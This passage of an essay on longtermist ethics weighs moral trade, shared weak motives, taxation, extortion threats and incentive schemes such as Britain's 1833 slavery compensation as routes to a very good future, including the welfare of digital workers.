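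The minority's share of resources before trading therefore matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are roughly ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources as in the whole population. If 1% of all people are altruists, about 10% of this group would be. If those altruists all held the correct view, the group owned everything in equal shares, and trade gained the altruists nothing, the future would achieve about 10% of what it could have, well short of the half needed to be mostly great. Altruists also disagree among themselves, so those who hold the correct view might own a much smaller share.

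The fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. If one person in a thousand holds it and would act on it, the chance of finding at least one such person among five randomly chosen rulers is about 0.5%. Among a thousand rulers the chance is 63%, and among a million it is almost certain. Real rulers aren't a random sample, but having more of them still makes it more likely that at least one will defend a correct but unpopular view.

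Seeking power usually wouldn't achieve much, even for someone who does so because she expects nobody else to share her values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person with a billionth of the world's power. If she managed to increase it a hundredfold, she might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million. They think that if people's values tend to converge, she could accomplish more by helping humanity survive and make better decisions.

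People also have to actually make trades. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about moral trade, once suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support. Neither side would lose ground, but Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged such deals. Perhaps each side overrates its own campaigning, or its donors care more about showing loyalty than about changing the law. People also become less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred when offered money for it, though they may compromise in return for a concession on another sacred matter.

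Superintelligent AI could remove some of these barriers by finding new deals and enforcing unbreakable contracts. But bargains still favor the side with more power. The rival's workers own nothing, so what they get depends entirely on how much the campaigners are able and willing to pay.

### Weak motives that many people share

If enough people care slightly about the same thing, they may not need a strongly motivated minority. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little.

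Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy filled with copies of herself at 1,000 and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, whoever owns it. Acting alone, she will choose the copies. But if everyone agrees to create flourishing civilisations, each person gets a result she values at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, so they would all have reason to agree. The deal would be worth making with more than 1,000 participants, and the number needed depends on how strongly people prefer their own projects.

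But each person would do better still if only the others contributed. If everyone else keeps the agreement and Ruth fills her own galaxy with copies of herself, she gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would give her a reason to sign, but one stubborn or confused person could block it. If only 90% of them had to sign, Ruth could reasonably expect her signature to make no difference. She might even alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about flourishing civilisations, knowing that nobody would then ask her to contribute.

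Taxes avoid these problems because Ruth can vote for everyone to pay a share that she would never pay alone. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people for purposes they broadly support. A sole ruler with the preferences in this example would have nobody to make the agreement with, so she would fill every galaxy with copies of herself.

One exotic idea would give even a sole ruler a reason to cooperate. If the universe contains a great many others who reason as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs, so if she chooses what they all value, many of them have probably done the same. This would persuade only a ruler who accepted a disputed theory of rational choice and believed that these distant others were sufficiently like her.

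The argument for taxes also depends on what people want. Today they seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their money on good causes, even when they learn that some charities achieve far more than others. If that reflects what they want, a deal that makes each dollar do more good won't make them want to give more. People might also agree on the wrong thing. Suppose a nationalist values his nation's glory 100 times as much as the general good. An agreement with a billion fellow citizens to pursue glory is worth ten times as much to him as one with ten billion people to pursue the general good. A large majority might even agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

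Still, this is the most hopeful argument about people whose moral motives are weak. It requires them to care a little about something good and to accept a procedure that makes everyone pay for it. Voters already accept such procedures for roads and armies, though they also benefit from both.

### Threats

People who can trade can also threaten each other. Suppose somebody who cares nothing for digital minds tells Ruth that he will create a million suffering digital minds unless she gives him $1 billion. If she pays, she has less money to help anyone. If she refuses, he may carry out the threat to show that he is serious. He chose Ruth because she cares about digital minds, so the moral motivation that leads her to help them also makes her a target.

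Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, making things as bad as they can, and use the other 99% as well as possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, this future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the best possible. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

People disagree about whether anyone should count bad things so heavily, and nobody knows how common such threats would be. Researchers publish little about them, partly because explaining how threats work might encourage people to make them. Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion.

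If people could prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill would be much more optimistic about trade. People who need only a modest share of resources to satisfy their moral view could probably buy that share cheaply. Trade would still fall short if, on the correct view, more resources are always better. Laws already forbid blackmail, but legislators haven't found a clear line that would rule out every threat of this kind. Some groups would also expect to gain from threats, so they might not accept such a law.

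### Making it pay to do right

Someone has to want a tax, a treaty or a ban on extortion before it can exist, but most of the people who obey it may have no moral motive. This is why Railton's proposal to make moral conduct serve people's existing aims is attractive. In *Moral realism*, a 1986 philosophy paper, he argues that societies sometimes already move in this direction. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group's members may organise, rebel or refuse to cooperate, which gives the rest of society a reason to treat them better.

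Railton expects this pressure to work well against theft, violence and broken promises, because almost everyone can harm others in these ways and almost everyone gains from forbidding them. He expects it to work badly where power is very unequal. Plantation slavery in the Americas, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organise at all, so they depend on other people to take up their interests.

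Digital workers could be in an even weaker position. Their owners could design them never to complain or strike, and even to enjoy work that is bad for them. An owner who relied on complaints would then not learn of the harm. Only people who cared about the workers, or laws that such people had passed, could protect them.

Britain's abolition of slavery shows how moral campaigners can succeed without first converting everyone who profits from a wrong. In August 1833, Parliament passed a law freeing more than 800,000 enslaved people across the British Empire. The law also promised slave-owners £20 million in compensation for the people it treated as their property. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes this payment as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. The compensation came to about £25 for each person freed, and HM Treasury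 (2020) puts the total at about 40% of the government's spending that year. According to The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*, the government didn't finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015.

In effect, the government paid slave-owners to drop their opposition, so they didn't have to agree that slavery was wrong. The money came from taxpayers, most of whom owned no slaves. Even so, an official in St Vincent complained about the compensation.

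Payment was only one cause of abolition. EBSCO's *1833, Act on the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* says that moral arguments, court cases and revolts by enslaved people, including one in Jamaica in 1831, had strengthened the campaign over several decades. Without them, Parliament might have seen no reason to spend the money. We can't know whether Parliament would have abolished slavery in 1833 without paying, so the case is stronger evidence that compensation can accompany a moral reform than that the reform required it.

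The bargain also reflected who had power. As History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) explains, the freed people received no compensation. The law freed children under six at once but forced adults into "apprenticeship" first. Parliament designed both provisions to appease the slave-owners and their allies. The settlement therefore required labour from the people with the strongest moral claim.

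A government could buy out the owners of digital workers in the same way. If owners expected $1,000 per worker, one of them could make a million copies the night before the law took effect. To prevent this, the government could fix the total in advance, as Parliament did, or count only the workers who existed before anyone proposed the law. A heavy tax on deleting workers would then keep Ruth's rival from going back to it, and Ruth could treat her workers well without losing business to him.

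Incentives work best when people already know what they want to prevent. A legislature can make deletion expensive once enough of its members think it is wrong, but it can't reward people for respecting a moral truth that nobody has discovered. Incentives also won't last if the people who control the law stop caring. The owners would always have a reason to campaign for repeal, and the workers might have no vote.

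Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a view on which self-interest might lead to a very good future without anyone designing the incentives. On this view, goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and anyone who has such an experience can tell that it is good. People looking for the best lives for themselves would then tend to discover the same wonderful experiences, and a world full of people enjoying them might be close to ideal.

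The best experiences might belong to minds so different from ours that no human could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat couldn't understand human life without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person would have no reason to create such minds, or any others that did nothing for her. Self-interest could therefore make existing people far better off without achieving most of the good that is possible.

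### Steady improvement

All these routes to a mostly-great future could fail, which strengthens the case for steady improvement. A reader made that case to Moorhouse in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, comparing society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The reader argued that the crew should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters, and accept that it may never reach the best ones.

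A simple calculation shows how the disagreement depends on the chance of success. Suppose steady improvement would certainly achieve 5% of the best feasible value, while aiming for a mostly-great future would achieve 60% if it worked and 1% if it failed. With a 10% chance of success, the more ambitious aim would achieve 6.9% on average, which is better than steady improvement, but with a 5% chance it would achieve just under 4%. The two are equal when the chance of success is about 6.8%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones this precisely.

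Moorhouse replied that he doesn't want people to do whatever gives the highest chance of a great future. Following that rule could mean giving one person total power and hoping for the best, which might do terrible harm if the hope was mistaken. He uses the chance of a great future as a rough guide for comparing plans, and accepts that a plan with the highest expected value might still be wrong. He hopes the two approaches will mostly agree in practice, partly because concentrated power, for example, looks bad under both.

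The two approaches can still conflict. The philosopher Gerald Gaus warned that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal. Suppose the owners of digital workers offered to stop all painful training immediately in return for permanent rights over their workers. The deal would spare many workers suffering this year, but it would prevent later generations from freeing them. A temporary deal would keep more options open. Tomasik imagines a legislature that lets a company use a painful training method only when an ethics committee agrees it is necessary. This rule would reduce suffering at once, and a later legislature could still ban the method altogether.
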